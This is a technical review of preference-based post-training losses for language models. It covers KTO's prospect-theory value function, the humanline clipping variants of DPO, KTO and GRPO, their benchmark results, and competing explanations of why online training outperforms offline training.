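OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations written by volunteers, provided a case closer to naturally unpaired data. Keeping one output per prompt removed 72 percent of the data. GPT-4 preferred the answers of a Mistral 7B model trained with KTO on the remainder to the dataset's own answers 63.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.2 percent for KTO on all the data and 60.0 percent for DPO. These figures have margins of error of nearly 4 points, so the ranking is suggestive at best. But in 214 comparisons for each method, human judges preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's 72.9 percent of the time and DPO's 62.1 percent, a significant difference. The human judges and GPT-4 agreed on individual answers only about two thirds of the time, which is a reason for some caution about all the results that depend on an automatic judge.

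### Changing the value function

The last three rows of the Zephyr table show what the parts of KTO contribute. Fixing the reference point at 0 lowers the score by 4.0 points on GSM8K and 3.6 on BBH, and barely affects AlpacaEval 2. The reference point seems to help, but KTO keeps most of its lead over DPO without it.

The concave variant changes only the curve, replacing $1-\sigma$ with $-\log\sigma$, which DPO uses. It loses 11.0 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on BBH, and ends up close to DPO on every test in the table. This is the most informative of the three changes because the two curves behave alike for examples that the policy has already learned, and differ in whether the weight of a very difficult example fades or stays high. In this experiment, KTO's advantage therefore comes mainly from the flattening of the curve for losses, and much less from the reference point. Diminishing sensitivity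 to losses is part of prospect theory, but Nishimori and colleagues would also recommend it when labels are unreliable, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

In the risk-neutral variant the value function is a straight line, so every example keeps the same weight however far training has moved it. The BBH score falls from 52.6 to 6.1. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe this as a total collapse, though the same model still scores slightly higher than DPO on GSM8K and AlpacaEval 2. A straight line is a weak comparison because the probability of a bad output can keep shrinking towards zero and its logarithm has no lower limit, so the loss can fall indefinitely while the policy deteriorates. The result shows that training needs some curve that levels off, which many curves with no connection to human psychology do.

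A variant of KTO saves memory by omitting the reference model and treating every output as equally likely under it. With $\lambda_D$ at 1.75, this variant scored 47.5 on GSM8K and 51.6 on BBH, below standard KTO and above DPO on both. It was also more sensitive to the choice of multipliers.

Even within standard KTO, the best curve depended on the task. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the programming score from 30.9 to 33.2 but lowered BBH from 52.6 to 49.8. Raising it to 0.5 reduced GSM8K by 8.5 points and BBH by less than 1. If the benefit came from one fixed human curve, the best setting would presumably not vary this much between tasks.

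Other researchers have since applied KTO to new kinds of model and feedback. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) works with diffusion models, which Ethayarajh and colleagues had listed as future work. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on KTO's loss to train models on program code. Both keep the logistic value function and the separate multipliers.

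Ethayarajh and colleagues found that the best losses have inductive biases with counterparts in prospect theory, which suggests to them that these losses work partly because they reflect human biases. They don't claim that any one HALO is best everywhere. Most benchmarks reward good answers more than they punish bad ones, so extra weight on good examples usually helps, but a developer who wants to prevent toxic output may need to put more weight on bad examples. They also leave open which value function and reference point best describe how people perceive text, and how much these vary from person to person. KTO's success can't show which function is best, because its curve comes from research on choices about money and was altered to make training easier.

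## Human probability weighting in the loss

KTO uses the value function from prospect theory but leaves probabilities unweighted. Liu and colleagues, in a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, add the theory's probability weighting function. They argue that online training beats offline training because samples from the current policy resemble what people believe the model can produce. If they are right, a developer could get the same resemblance with outputs from any source by having the loss use them selectively, in a way that imitates human perception. This would avoid most of the cost of online training.

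### Why fresh samples might suit people better

Reinforcement-learning theory already had several explanations for why online training works better than offline training. Fresh samples may cover more of the outputs that matter. Online training may also give a model practice in producing good answers, whereas offline training mostly teaches it to tell good answers from bad. Or online training may limit the search to a simpler set of policies. Liu and colleagues do not dispute these explanations and add their own.

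They start from the log-ratio of an output, which Ethayarajh and colleagues had already used in place of money. In the Chicago Booth article *AI Works Better When It’s a Little Bit Human*, Ethayarajh explains that this replaces the money someone might gain with the information they might gain. The outputs the model might write are then the possible outcomes of a gamble $Z$. Each output has a perceived probability $\omega$ and a felt value $v$, which depends on the loss the developer chooses. The subjective expected utility $u(Z;\omega)$ is the sum of each output's weight times its value, as in the earlier gamble.

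Nobody can observe $\omega$, so the developer trains on outputs from some other distribution $Q$. A short proof limits how much this can matter:

$$\big|u(Z;\omega) - u(Z;Q)\big| \;\le\; \|v\|_\infty\,\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\omega\,\|\,Q)}$$

Here $\|v\|_\infty$ is the largest felt value, ignoring its sign. The two utilities differ by the sum of $(\omega - Q)\,v$ over the outcomes, and that sum can't exceed the largest felt value times the total absolute difference between the two distributions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then caps the total difference at the square root in the formula. (The proof treats perceived weights as probabilities that add up to 1, although the three weights in the earlier gamble add up to only about 0.87.)

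Suppose a policy gives poor answers 20 percent of the time, ordinary ones 60 percent and excellent ones 20 percent, but people overrate the extremes and perceive 30, 40 and 30 percent. If no felt value is larger than 1, training on the policy's own samples gives an error of at most 0.40 in estimated human utility. With answers from a weaker model, say 60 percent poor, 30 percent ordinary and 10 percent excellent, the limit rises to 0.69. With answers from a stronger model, at 5, 25 and 70 percent, it rises to 0.97. A large divergence between the sampled and perceived probabilities makes a large error possible, but not certain.

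The bound also doesn't establish that fresh samples are closer to human perception than other data. For that, Liu and colleagues rely on an informal argument about the shapes of the distributions. They order the good answers to a prompt from the smallest log-ratio to the largest. People perceive a distorted copy of the policy's own distribution, so samples from the policy roughly match what people perceive. Text from a weaker model matches less closely. The policy is less likely to write such text than the weaker model was, so the log-ratios are low on average and the outcomes cluster at the low end. With text from a stronger model, they cluster at the high end.

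On this account, online data aren't ideal either, because they show what the policy actually produces, without the distortions of human perception. An ideal training set would contain outputs in the proportions that people perceive, and it wouldn't matter which model wrote them.

### From rejection sampling to clipping

Rejection sampling is a standard way to draw from one distribution using samples from another. To imitate the policy using text from the reference model, the method divides each candidate's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model. $M$ is the largest value this ratio can take. For each candidate, the method draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and rejects the candidate if its ratio is below $M \times U$. It therefore always keeps a candidate whose ratio is $M$, and keeps one whose ratio is $M/2$ half the time.

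Liu and colleagues want to imitate the policy as people perceive it, so they replace each output's probability $p$ with its weight. Two approximations make this manageable. They assume that outputs even better or even worse than the one in question have almost no probability in total, which reduces the cumulative formula to $w(p)$. They also note that any particular long output is extremely improbable, which brings the denominator of the weighting function close to 1 and leaves

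$$w(p) \approx p^{\gamma}$$

With the median $\gamma$ of 0.61, people would perceive a one-in-a-million output as having a chance of about 1 in 4,600. Such probabilities are far outside the range for which Tversky and Kahneman recommend their formula. The approximation $p^{\gamma}$ is convenient, though, because an output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so $p^{\gamma}$ splits into one factor per token and the test can run token by token.

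Applying the exponent to both models' probabilities turns the rejection test into

$$\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)^{\gamma} < M\,U \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} < M'B$$

where $M' = M^{1/\gamma}$ is the largest possible token ratio and $B = U^{1/\gamma}$. The random number $B$ follows a Beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, here $\gamma$ and 1. If people perceived probabilities accurately, $\gamma$ would be 1 and $B$ would be an ordinary uniform random number. The table shows how often tokens survive if the largest possible ratio is 4.

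| Token's ratio | Survival with accurate perception ($\gamma = 1$) | Survival with median human perception ($\gamma = 0.61$) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 6% | 18% |

The human version of the test is more lenient towards tokens that the policy has made less likely. This is the token-level form of people's overweighting of rare outcomes.

Using the test directly in training would cause trouble. If training replaced only the rejected tokens, the resulting text might not make sense. If it set their log-ratios to zero, it could upset losses such as KTO, in which all the tokens together determine how strongly an output counts. In online training both models also keep changing, and a person's expectations might come from the current policy or from an earlier version. Liu and colleagues therefore define humanline sampling, which tests the ratio in both directions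 and leaves every token in its place. It rejects a token if

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} < M_P B_P \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} < M_R B_R$$

Rejection now means only that the token has no effect of its own on the update. $M_P$ and $M_R$ are upper limits on the two ratios, and $B_P$ and $B_R$ are independent Beta variables. Both parameters of each Beta distribution can be adjusted, whereas the derivation from prospect theory fixed one of them at 1.

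The link to PPO and GRPO comes from making these random thresholds less and less random. Give $B_P$ a mean of $\varepsilon_P / M_P$, so that the threshold $M_P B_P$ is $\varepsilon_P$ on average, and let both its parameters grow in proportion to a number $\kappa$. The variance of $B_P$ is then its mean, times one minus its mean, divided by $\kappa + 1$. For a largest ratio of 4 and an average threshold of 0.8, the threshold's standard deviation is about 0.48 when $\kappa$ is 10 and 0.016 when $\kappa$ is 10,000. In the limit it is a fixed number. Doing the same with $B_R$ leaves a simple rule, under which a token counts only if

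$$\varepsilon_P \;\le\; \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \;\le\; \varepsilon_R$$

Setting the limits to $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ gives PPO's clipping range. Outside that range, the clipped term contributes nothing to the update, like a rejected token in humanline sampling. The claim that PPO and GRPO are already "perceptual losses" is based on this theorem, although the exponent estimated from people drops out of the formula in the limit.

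The theorem covers only the clipped term. A token outside the range can still affect training through the unclipped term, for example when a good token has become much less likely. Liu and colleagues see this as an incomplete version of the human bias. To complete it, they clip the ratios before using them in the loss.

### The humanline algorithm

A humanline variant can start from any loss that compares a policy with a reference model, including DPO, KTO and GRPO. Each training step then goes as follows:

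1. Compute the log-ratio of every token, and replace any value below −1.5 or above 1.5 with the nearer limit.
2. Compute the usual loss from the clipped log-ratios, and work out the update to the policy without yet applying it.
3. On every $k$-th step, copy the policy's current weights into the reference model.
4. Apply the update to the policy.

The order of the last two operations matters because copying the policy to the reference model after the update would make the two models identical, and every log-ratio at the next step would be 0. Copying it before the update leaves the reference model one update behind. The psychological justification is that people judge a model by what they have recently come to expect of it, so the reference point should move as the policy improves.

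The clipping range corresponds to probability ratios between 0.22 and 4.48, much wider than the 0.85 to 1.15 in the paper's usual GRPO objective. Liu and colleagues chose clipping over the more general humanline sampling because it runs faster, has fewer settings, is more stable and performs at least as well. Earlier work had clipped ratios more than once or used uneven limits, but they know of no previous use of this exact combination. A loss without a reference model can't have a humanline variant, since it has no model to copy the policy into and no ratio to clip.

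A preferred answer of three tokens shows what the early clipping does.

| Token | Probability under the policy | Probability under the reference model | Log-ratio | Clipped log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Second | 0.02 | 0.20 | −2.303 | −1.500 |
| Third | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.792 | 1.500 |
| Whole answer | | | −0.416 | 0.095 |

Without clipping, the log-ratio of the answer is −0.416, so the policy is about a third less likely to write it than the reference model is. With clipping, the answer looks about 10 percent more likely. Clipping affects the update even more. Ordinary DPO would raise the probability of all three tokens, but humanline DPO raises only the first, because a small change in the probability of either of the other two leaves its clipped value unchanged.

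Ignoring the third token makes sense, since its probability has already risen sixfold. The second is a good token that has become ten times less likely, and ordinary GRPO would still push its probability back up. Humanline GRPO clips the ratio to 0.22 before applying its usual objective, so it doesn't push the probability up.

The neglect lasts only until the policy is next copied into the reference model. Suppose that happens at this step. The reference model now gives the second token a probability of 0.02, the same as the policy before its next update. At the next step, the token's log-ratio measures only the effect of that one update, so it probably falls inside the range again and training can raise the token's probability. However, the loss keeps no record that the probability was once 0.20. If the policy is copied at every step, the clip therefore affects only tokens whose probability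 changes by a factor of more than about 4.5 in a single update.

Frequent copying also holds the policy less closely to the starting model. In standard DPO and KTO the reference model never changes, so the loss measures how far the policy has moved since training began, whereas in the humanline variants it measures only recent movement. The separate KL penalty in the instruction-following GRPO runs also uses the frequently updated copy, which saves the memory that a third model would need.

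A developer who adopts the method can keep the settings of the original loss but may have to change the learning rate or the maximum gradient norm, which caps the size of each update. Clipping and copying both shrink the updates by keeping the ratios small, which is a reason to raise the cap, but a moving reference model also makes training less stable, which is a reason to lower it. When they added humanline, Liu and colleagues raised the cap from 1 to 4 for offline KTO and lowered it from 0.5 to 0.1 for online KTO.

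### Results on following instructions

The main experiments trained Llama3-8B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, on about 10,000 pairs of answers. For the offline runs, a separate copy of the model had written the answers, and a reward model called ArmoRM had scored them. For the online runs, Liu and colleagues used the same reward model and prompts from the same collection, but the policy in training wrote the answers. They drew eight answers to each prompt and kept the best and the worst as a pair, unless the two scores were nearly equal. That rule discarded 18 percent of the pairs, so they added prompts to replace them.

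In the "online" runs, the policy generated new answers only once every 32 steps, for 1,024 prompts at a time, because sampling more often was slower and gave worse results with DPO and KTO. The online GRPO runs used groups of only two answers so that all the methods trained on a similar amount of data. Every advantage was therefore 1 or −1, and GRPO couldn't use finer differences in score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show GRPO at its best, so matching their online GRPO is easier than matching a well-tuned one.

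They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 judging each model's answers against GPT-4 Turbo's. The benchmark gives a raw win rate and a length-controlled one, which adjusts statistically for automatic judges' tendency to favour long answers.

| Loss | Win rate (%) | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online | Online with humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Length-controlled | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 | 26.1 |
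| GRPO | Raw | 12.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 | 21.6 |
| DPO | Length-controlled | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| DPO | Raw | 16.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| KTO | Length-controlled | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.8 |
| KTO | Raw | 14.1 | 14.7 | 19.5 | 18.8 |

On the length-controlled measure, humanline closes nearly all of the gap between offline and online training for all three losses. The improvements over plain offline training are statistically significant, even after correcting for multiple comparisons. It is harder to show that humanline equals online training. The humanline DPO score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a real difference of two or three points in either direction could easily go undetected.

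Adding humanline to online training improves results on the length-controlled measure by only 0.3 to 1.9 points. The theory predicts a small gain because fresh samples are already close to what people perceive, which leaves less to correct.

The raw win rates are less favourable. Humanline closes most of the gap for GRPO and about 60 percent of it for DPO, but for KTO it gains only 0.6 of a possible 5.3 points. Humanline KTO's answers are about a fifth shorter than online KTO's, which evidently lowered their win rate. There is a good case for using the length-controlled figure, since few developers want a model that wins by padding its answers. Still, it is a little awkward that the best evidence for building in human biases depends on a measure that removes one, the preference for longer answers that automatic judges share with people.

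The method does not always shorten answers. Liu and colleagues repeated the offline runs on answers that Gemma2-9B-Instruct, a Google model, gave to the same prompts. In these runs, humanline raised KTO's raw win rate from 15.3 to 20.3, slightly above the 19.5 of online KTO, and the answers became a little longer.

These Gemma runs also test the claim about data sources better than the main experiment, in which a copy of the initial policy had written the offline data. With text from a different family of models, the length-controlled win rates rose from 18.1 to 22.2 for KTO, from 18.6 to 26.3 for DPO and from 12.6 to 24.2 for GRPO. The method evidently doesn't need text from the policy's family, at least when the other model is of similar size and quality.

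### Which offline data will do

The choice of data mattered more with a larger policy. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma2-27B-Instruct with DPO on the same two sets of offline answers. The scores below have standard errors of about 1.5 to 1.7 points.

| Training of Gemma2-27B-Instruct | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9 | 35.5 |
| Offline, answers by Llama3-8B | 48.6 | 32.4 |
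| Offline with humanline, answers by Llama3-8B | 56.3 | 44.5 |
| Offline, answers by Gemma2-9B | 56.6 | 45.2 |
| Offline with humanline, answers by Gemma2-9B | 67.5 | 61.4 |
| Online | 66.5 | 74.2 |

Humanline helped with both sets of answers, but it matched online training only with the Gemma2-9B answers, and only on the length-controlled measure. On the raw measure, online training was still almost 13 points ahead, far more than chance would explain. Online training's raw rate is well above its length-controlled rate, which suggests that long answers account for part of the lead.

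Plain DPO on Gemma2-9B's answers scored about the same as humanline DPO on Llama3-8B's answers on both measures, so a developer free to choose the data could have got about the same improvement without changing the loss. The comparison is imperfect because the two data sets used different values of $\beta$. Combining Gemma2-9B's answers with humanline DPO worked better than either change alone, and improvements from humanline persisted at this size for KTO and GRPO as well.

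Liu and colleagues recommend predicting which offline data will be good enough from the average log-probability that the reference model gives to the tokens of an answer. Calculating this takes little compute and is done before training starts, when the reference model is still identical to the policy. They divided their data into quarters by this average and trained a model with humanline DPO on each. The lowest quarter, with averages between −1.03 and −0.36, gave significantly worse results than the rest. The starting model gave a typical token in that quarter a probability between 36 and 70 percent, and a typical token in the other quarters a probability above 70 percent.

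Their explanation is that the policy assigns low probability to the tokens in unlikely answers, so these tokens' probability ratios move outside the clipping range more often. Clipped tokens add nothing to the update, so the model learns less from the same number of examples.

"Data from anywhere" therefore has a narrow meaning. The good offline answers were those the policy might well have written itself, and every offline answer in these instruction-following tests came from another instruction-tuned model, not from a person. Liu and colleagues say that humanline can't make arbitrary offline data match online training. Chicago Booth suggests that more businesses could use their own data to keep models up to date if the method works broadly. But material written by a firm's employees may have a low probability under a language model, so the firm would do well to check the average log-probability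 first.

### Training time

If humanline GRPO on offline data does match online GRPO in quality, it saves a lot of time. On four H100 processors, a common type of chip for training AI models, online GRPO took more than 12 times as long as plain offline GRPO. Humanline GRPO on offline data took about twice as long as plain offline GRPO, and so less than a sixth as long as online GRPO. It was slower than plain offline GRPO because it copies the weights at every step. Copying them every four steps did not hurt performance in the GRPO runs, so that overhead could be reduced.

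Two features of the comparison favour humanline. First, the offline answers and their scores already existed, while the online runs had to produce both during training. A developer who had to commission a data set would save less, although they could reuse it for many training runs. Second, the online runs alternated between writing answers and training. Large developers often do both at once, and Liu and colleagues leave open how much time fully overlapping them would save.

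### Mathematics with delayed samples

A second set of experiments used mathematics problems, for which a program can check the final answer. Training on such tasks usually draws new samples at every step. The model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, chosen for its small size because long chains of reasoning take up a lot of memory. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and the reward put 80 percent of its weight on a correct answer and the rest on the right format.

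Liu and colleagues then made sampling 64 times less frequent. The policy generated enough solutions for 64 training steps before each round of training, so the total amount of data stayed the same. Ordinary GRPO did significantly worse under this schedule. Humanline GRPO matched the reward of fully online training within 1,000 steps. After 1,600 steps, both had an accuracy of 0.593 ± 0.019 on MATH500, a test of 500 problems. The clipping range was the same as for instruction following.

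However, copying at every step, which had worked best for instructions, made the reward collapse. Intervals between 12 and 24 steps avoided the collapse and still closed the gap, but they slowed early learning. Liu and colleagues attribute the instability to the small size of the model. Developers have to find the interval $k$ by trial, and a wrong value can make training fail.

The solutions in this experiment came from the policy itself, which produced 25 fresh batches over 1,600 steps, so they were never more than 64 steps out of date. The experiment shows that humanline tolerates stale data in mathematics. This is useful because a developer can then run sampling, scoring and training at the same time on different machines. According to Ethayarajh, the Chinese coding model GLM-5 used a similar compromise. Chicago Booth describes the result as the humanline variant of offline training,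 but the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn mathematics equally well from a fixed set of solutions by other models.

It is also unclear why human perception should matter here, since a program decides whether an answer is correct without using anyone's sense of probability. Liu and colleagues suggest that human biases may still be useful because the reasoning is in language, which is a human abstraction, but none of the mathematics runs tests this possibility.

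### Limits that the theory's authors acknowledge

Liu and colleagues found empirically that humanline training matches online training, but they don't claim a formal guarantee that it will. They don't know whether some tasks strictly require fresh samples from the policy, or whether another measure would indicate the quality of offline data better than average log-probability does.

The psychological premise is also untested for text. Prospect theory has support outside choices about money, and Tversky and Kahneman say the 1992 version covers choices with unknown probabilities as well as known ones. That helps the analogy somewhat, since nobody tells chatbot users how likely each answer was. Liu and colleagues accept the remaining gap because their main aim is to improve post-training, and they would welcome a new theory of how people perceive probability in language model output.

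They also ask whether $\gamma$, the constant that sets how strongly a person distorts probabilities, should vary from one person to another. Humanline sampling can include such a constant, but the clipping version that produced the results above has only an upper and a lower limit. Liu and colleagues chose −1.5 and 1.5 for these limits because those values worked best in training.

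## Whether resemblance to human perception explains the gains

Ethayarajh, Liu and their colleagues explain the success of KTO and the humanline variants partly by the resemblance between these losses and human judgment, but the resemblance might be incidental. Curves that flatten, limits on the size of an update and moving reference models all have practical uses in optimization, whether or not human perception works similarly. Choosing between the explanations requires cases where they predict different results, and the published experiments contain only a few.

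### Rival explanations of the online advantage

In the standard set-up, online and offline training start from the same human comparisons, which online methods first turn into a reward model, so it isn't obvious why online training should do better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, point out that a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it learned from, and that sampling from the policy adds none. They prove that online and offline training have the same best policies under idealized conditions, chiefly that the reward models and the policies can represent the same set of rewards. Any explanation of the online advantage therefore has to identify where practice departs from these conditions.

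*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation based on coverage, or how well the data include the outputs a policy might produce. Suppose the reference model writes answers A and B about equally often and a nonsensical answer C once in a million times. The data contain only comparisons of A with B. A policy that writes A two thirds of the time and B one third has the same DPO loss as one that writes A 2 percent of the time, B 1 percent and C 97 percent, because the loss depends only on the ratio of A to B. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.06 for the first policy and 13.3 for the second, so a KL penalty would easily distinguish them. But measuring that divergence requires samples from the policy itself, because C never appears in the data.

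Song and colleagues prove that methods such as DPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only under global coverage, which requires

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C$$

for every prompt, every output and every possible policy $\pi$. Online reinforcement learning needs this limit only for policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model, because its penalty keeps the policy there. To fix DPO, they add a KL penalty calculated on fresh outputs that nobody has labelled. Their method, HyPO, did better than DPO at summarizing posts and on general chat benchmarks. Some of the benefit of fresh samples therefore seems to come from controlling how far the policy drifts, which has no obvious connection with how people see probabilities.

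Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested coverage more directly in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the same loss for online and offline training on four tasks, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters. They saved all the outputs and labels from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new policy on the shuffled set. This set had the same coverage as the online run, but in three of the four tasks it gave little improvement over ordinary offline data. The exception was conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models, where it came much closer to online training. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the results much worse. Training a policy offline on answers from the finished online policy, which had a high win rate, didn't help much either,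 and the new policy's win rate stayed low.

Tang and colleagues suggest that offline training mainly teaches a policy to tell better answers from worse ones, while online training teaches it to generate answers. Policies trained offline identified the better answer in 60 to 70 percent of pairs, and policies trained online did so in fewer than half, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline runs, accuracy at identifying the better answer had little correlation with the quality of the writing. The gap in quality between online and offline policies remained with larger policies and with losses that don't contrast two answers.

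Swamy and colleagues' own explanation is that, for many problems, checking a solution is easier than finding one. A reward model can then learn a fairly simple checking rule from the comparisons, and reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are best under some simple rule, while offline training searches among all policies. They also considered whether online training does better by staying closer to the starting model, by making the computation easier, or by training the reward model on a wider range of data. They found evidence against each of these as a complete explanation, but they don't rule out that all of them contribute.

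Humanline complicates these accounts. Liu and colleagues changed the loss but kept the same offline answers, and the gap in length-controlled win rates almost disappeared. The offline data had the same coverage as before and still didn't follow the policy as it changed. The reward model was the same one that labelled the online data, and it still didn't guide a search through fresh samples. If any of these differences had caused the whole gap, changing the loss should not have nearly closed it. The raw win rates fit the older explanations better, since online training kept a large lead for KTO and for the 27-billion-parameter model. A good part of the gap in these tests evidently came from the loss, but this doesn't yet connect the loss's effect with human perception.

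### Clipping as a correction for old data

PPO's designers introduced clipping to keep training stable. The ratio that it limits also corrects for the data having come from an older version of the policy. If the current policy writes an answer twice as often as the older version did, the data contain half as many copies of that answer as they should, and giving each copy a weight of 2 corrects the average. But the weights for a whole answer multiply over its tokens. If each of 500 tokens has become 1 percent more likely, the whole answer has become about 145 times more likely, and a few such answers can outweigh the rest of the batch. Clipping introduces some statistical bias but greatly reduces variation from batch to batch.

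On this account, clipping should matter more as the data get older, regardless of who or what judges the answers. That fits the mathematics experiment, in which humanline GRPO compensated for the age of the solutions even though a program graded them.

Developers already train on slightly old data to save time. Liu and colleagues call this practice typical in large distributed systems, citing Noukhovitch and colleagues' *Asynchronous RLHF* (2024). They modelled their online DPO partly on a semi-online method from Lanchantin and colleagues' *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), which also draws samples less often than every step. More frequent sampling made their DPO and KTO results worse. This is a little awkward for the perceptual account, because samples from the newest policy should be the closest to what people think that policy can do. The result is consistent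 with Tang and colleagues' finding that a small delay is harmless, but if the age of the data were the only factor, fresher samples shouldn't do worse.

Humanline's wide clipping range, 0.22 to 4.48, also has a precedent unrelated to probability weighting. In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran PPO on fixed data without updating the reference model and found that a range of 0.25 to 4 worked best. They explained that the limits need to be looser when the reference model doesn't change.

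The explanations lead to different expectations for a new loss on unchanged offline data:

| Explanation of the online advantage | Expected effect of changing only the loss |
|---|---|
| Better coverage | Most of the gap remains |
| Practice in generating answers | Most of the gap remains |
| A simpler search, guided by a reward model | Most of the gap remains |
| Better control of updates | The gap shrinks, whether or not the change resembles human perception |
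| Closeness to human perception | The gap shrinks most when the change has a human shape |

The humanline results favour the last two rows over the others, at least when the measure adjusts for length. Only an experiment that varies the shape of the distortion can distinguish between those two. KTO comes closest to such an experiment because its loss aversion is adjustable.

### Loss aversion in KTO

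The general claim about human-aware losses (HALOs) is hard to test because the family is so broad. A HALO must have a value function that never decreases, but that function can reverse every human feature, weighing gains more than losses and becoming more sensitive farther from the reference point. The risk-neutral version of KTO, which scored 6.1 on the BBH reasoning test, is also a HALO.

Requiring a reference point excludes few losses from the family. PPO-Clip has no explicit reference point, so Ethayarajh and colleagues construct one in their proof by mixing the current and old policies in whatever proportion makes the average log-ratio zero. The same mixture would supply a reference point for any other loss that depends on the log-ratio through a suitable curve, however the loss was devised.

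Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two HALOs, DPO and offline PPO, with two losses outside the family, conditional fine-tuning and SLiC. The HALOs did as well or better at every size from 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, but the difference was significant only at 13 billion and above. The offline PPO rewards were just +1 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one, yet it matched DPO on every model except the largest. They take this as a sign that the right inductive bias can make up for a crude reward. The result supports that view but gives little evidence about which inductive bias is responsible. Unlike the other two losses, both HALOs compare the policy with a reference model, so the benefit may come from restraining the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that the usefulness of being a HALO is difficult to establish because both groups of losses are so diverse.

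Loss aversion gives a sharper test. KTO has none by default, and its recommended weights, if anything, favour good outputs. Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried other weights on the Zephyr model, using data with equal numbers of good and bad outputs. They kept the weight of bad outputs at 1 and varied the weight of good ones.

| Weight of good outputs | Weight of bad outputs relative to good | GSM8K (mathematics) | BBH (reasoning) | HumanEval (programming) |
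|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 47.0 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 52.0 | 50.6 | 30.3 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 30.9 |
| 1.33 | 0.75 | 52.0 | 45.4 | 32.8 |
| 2.00 | 0.50 | 43.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |

The top row is closest to human loss aversion, which Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis put at 1.955 on average. That setting scores 22 points lower than equal weights on BBH and 6.5 points lower on mathematics. If KTO worked because it copied people, a human degree of loss aversion should help, or at least do little harm.

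In the bottom row, doubling the weight of good outputs, the reverse of the human bias, also lowered both scores, and it reduced the mathematics score more than human-like loss aversion did. Equal weights gave the best result on both tests, and the simplest reading is that they suited this data set. The best balance seems to vary with the data, however. On a mixture of three other preference data sets, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the best results when good examples had four thirds of the total weight of bad ones, whereas on UltraFeedback, the data behind the table, equal totals worked best.

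These numbers are limited evidence because they come from one model and one pass over the data. BBH also counts only exact matches, so a change in how the model formats its answers could lower the score without affecting its reasoning. KTO also departs from prospect theory by weighting outputs according to their label rather than their position relative to the reference point. A fairer test of loss aversion would give a good output more weight when its log-ratio is below the reference point than when it is above. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this version but leave it to future work.

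The reference point and the flattening curve are the only remaining parts of KTO that could support an explanation based on human perception. The reference point had a modest effect, and Nishimori and colleagues' work on wrong labels gives an ordinary statistical reason for the flattening curve.

### Do humanline's formulas describe human perception?

Humanline's derivation is more detailed than KTO's, so readers can check whether each step preserves the connection to human perception. The following objections come from working through Liu and colleagues' formulas, not from a published critique.

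Prospect theory weights an outcome according to its rank among better and worse outcomes. Liu and colleagues assume that the outputs more extreme than the one being weighted have almost no total probability. This may be reasonable for an exceptionally good or bad answer, but an ordinary answer has many better and worse alternatives. In the earlier gamble, ignoring the chance of winning 100 dollars would raise the weight of the 50-dollar prize, which had a probability of 0.60, from 0.35 to 0.47, removing much of the human neglect of ordinary outcomes. After the second approximation, to $p^\gamma$, an output's weight depends only on its probability, so an excellent answer and a mediocre one that are equally probable get the same weight.

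The rejection test also produces a different distribution from the one it is meant to imitate. The proof assumes that the tokens come from the reference model, and it keeps each one with a probability proportional to $(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})^\gamma$. The surviving tokens therefore follow

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \times \left(\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^{\gamma} = \pi_\theta^{\,\gamma}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\,1-\gamma}$$

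up to a constant. This is a blend of the policy and the reference model. The perceived distribution should be proportional to $\pi_\theta^{\,\gamma}$ alone, and the test would produce that only if the reference model's tokens already came in the proportions that people perceive.

Suppose that, in a choice between two tokens, the reference model gives one token a probability of 0.10 and the policy gives it 0.40. With $\gamma$ at 0.61, a person would perceive the policy's probability as about 0.44, slightly more than the true 0.40, because people overrate the less likely option. The rejection test gives 0.25, which lies between the two models' probabilities. A statistician with no interest in perception might well choose such a compromise, since it partly corrects for the difference between the models and limits extreme weights.

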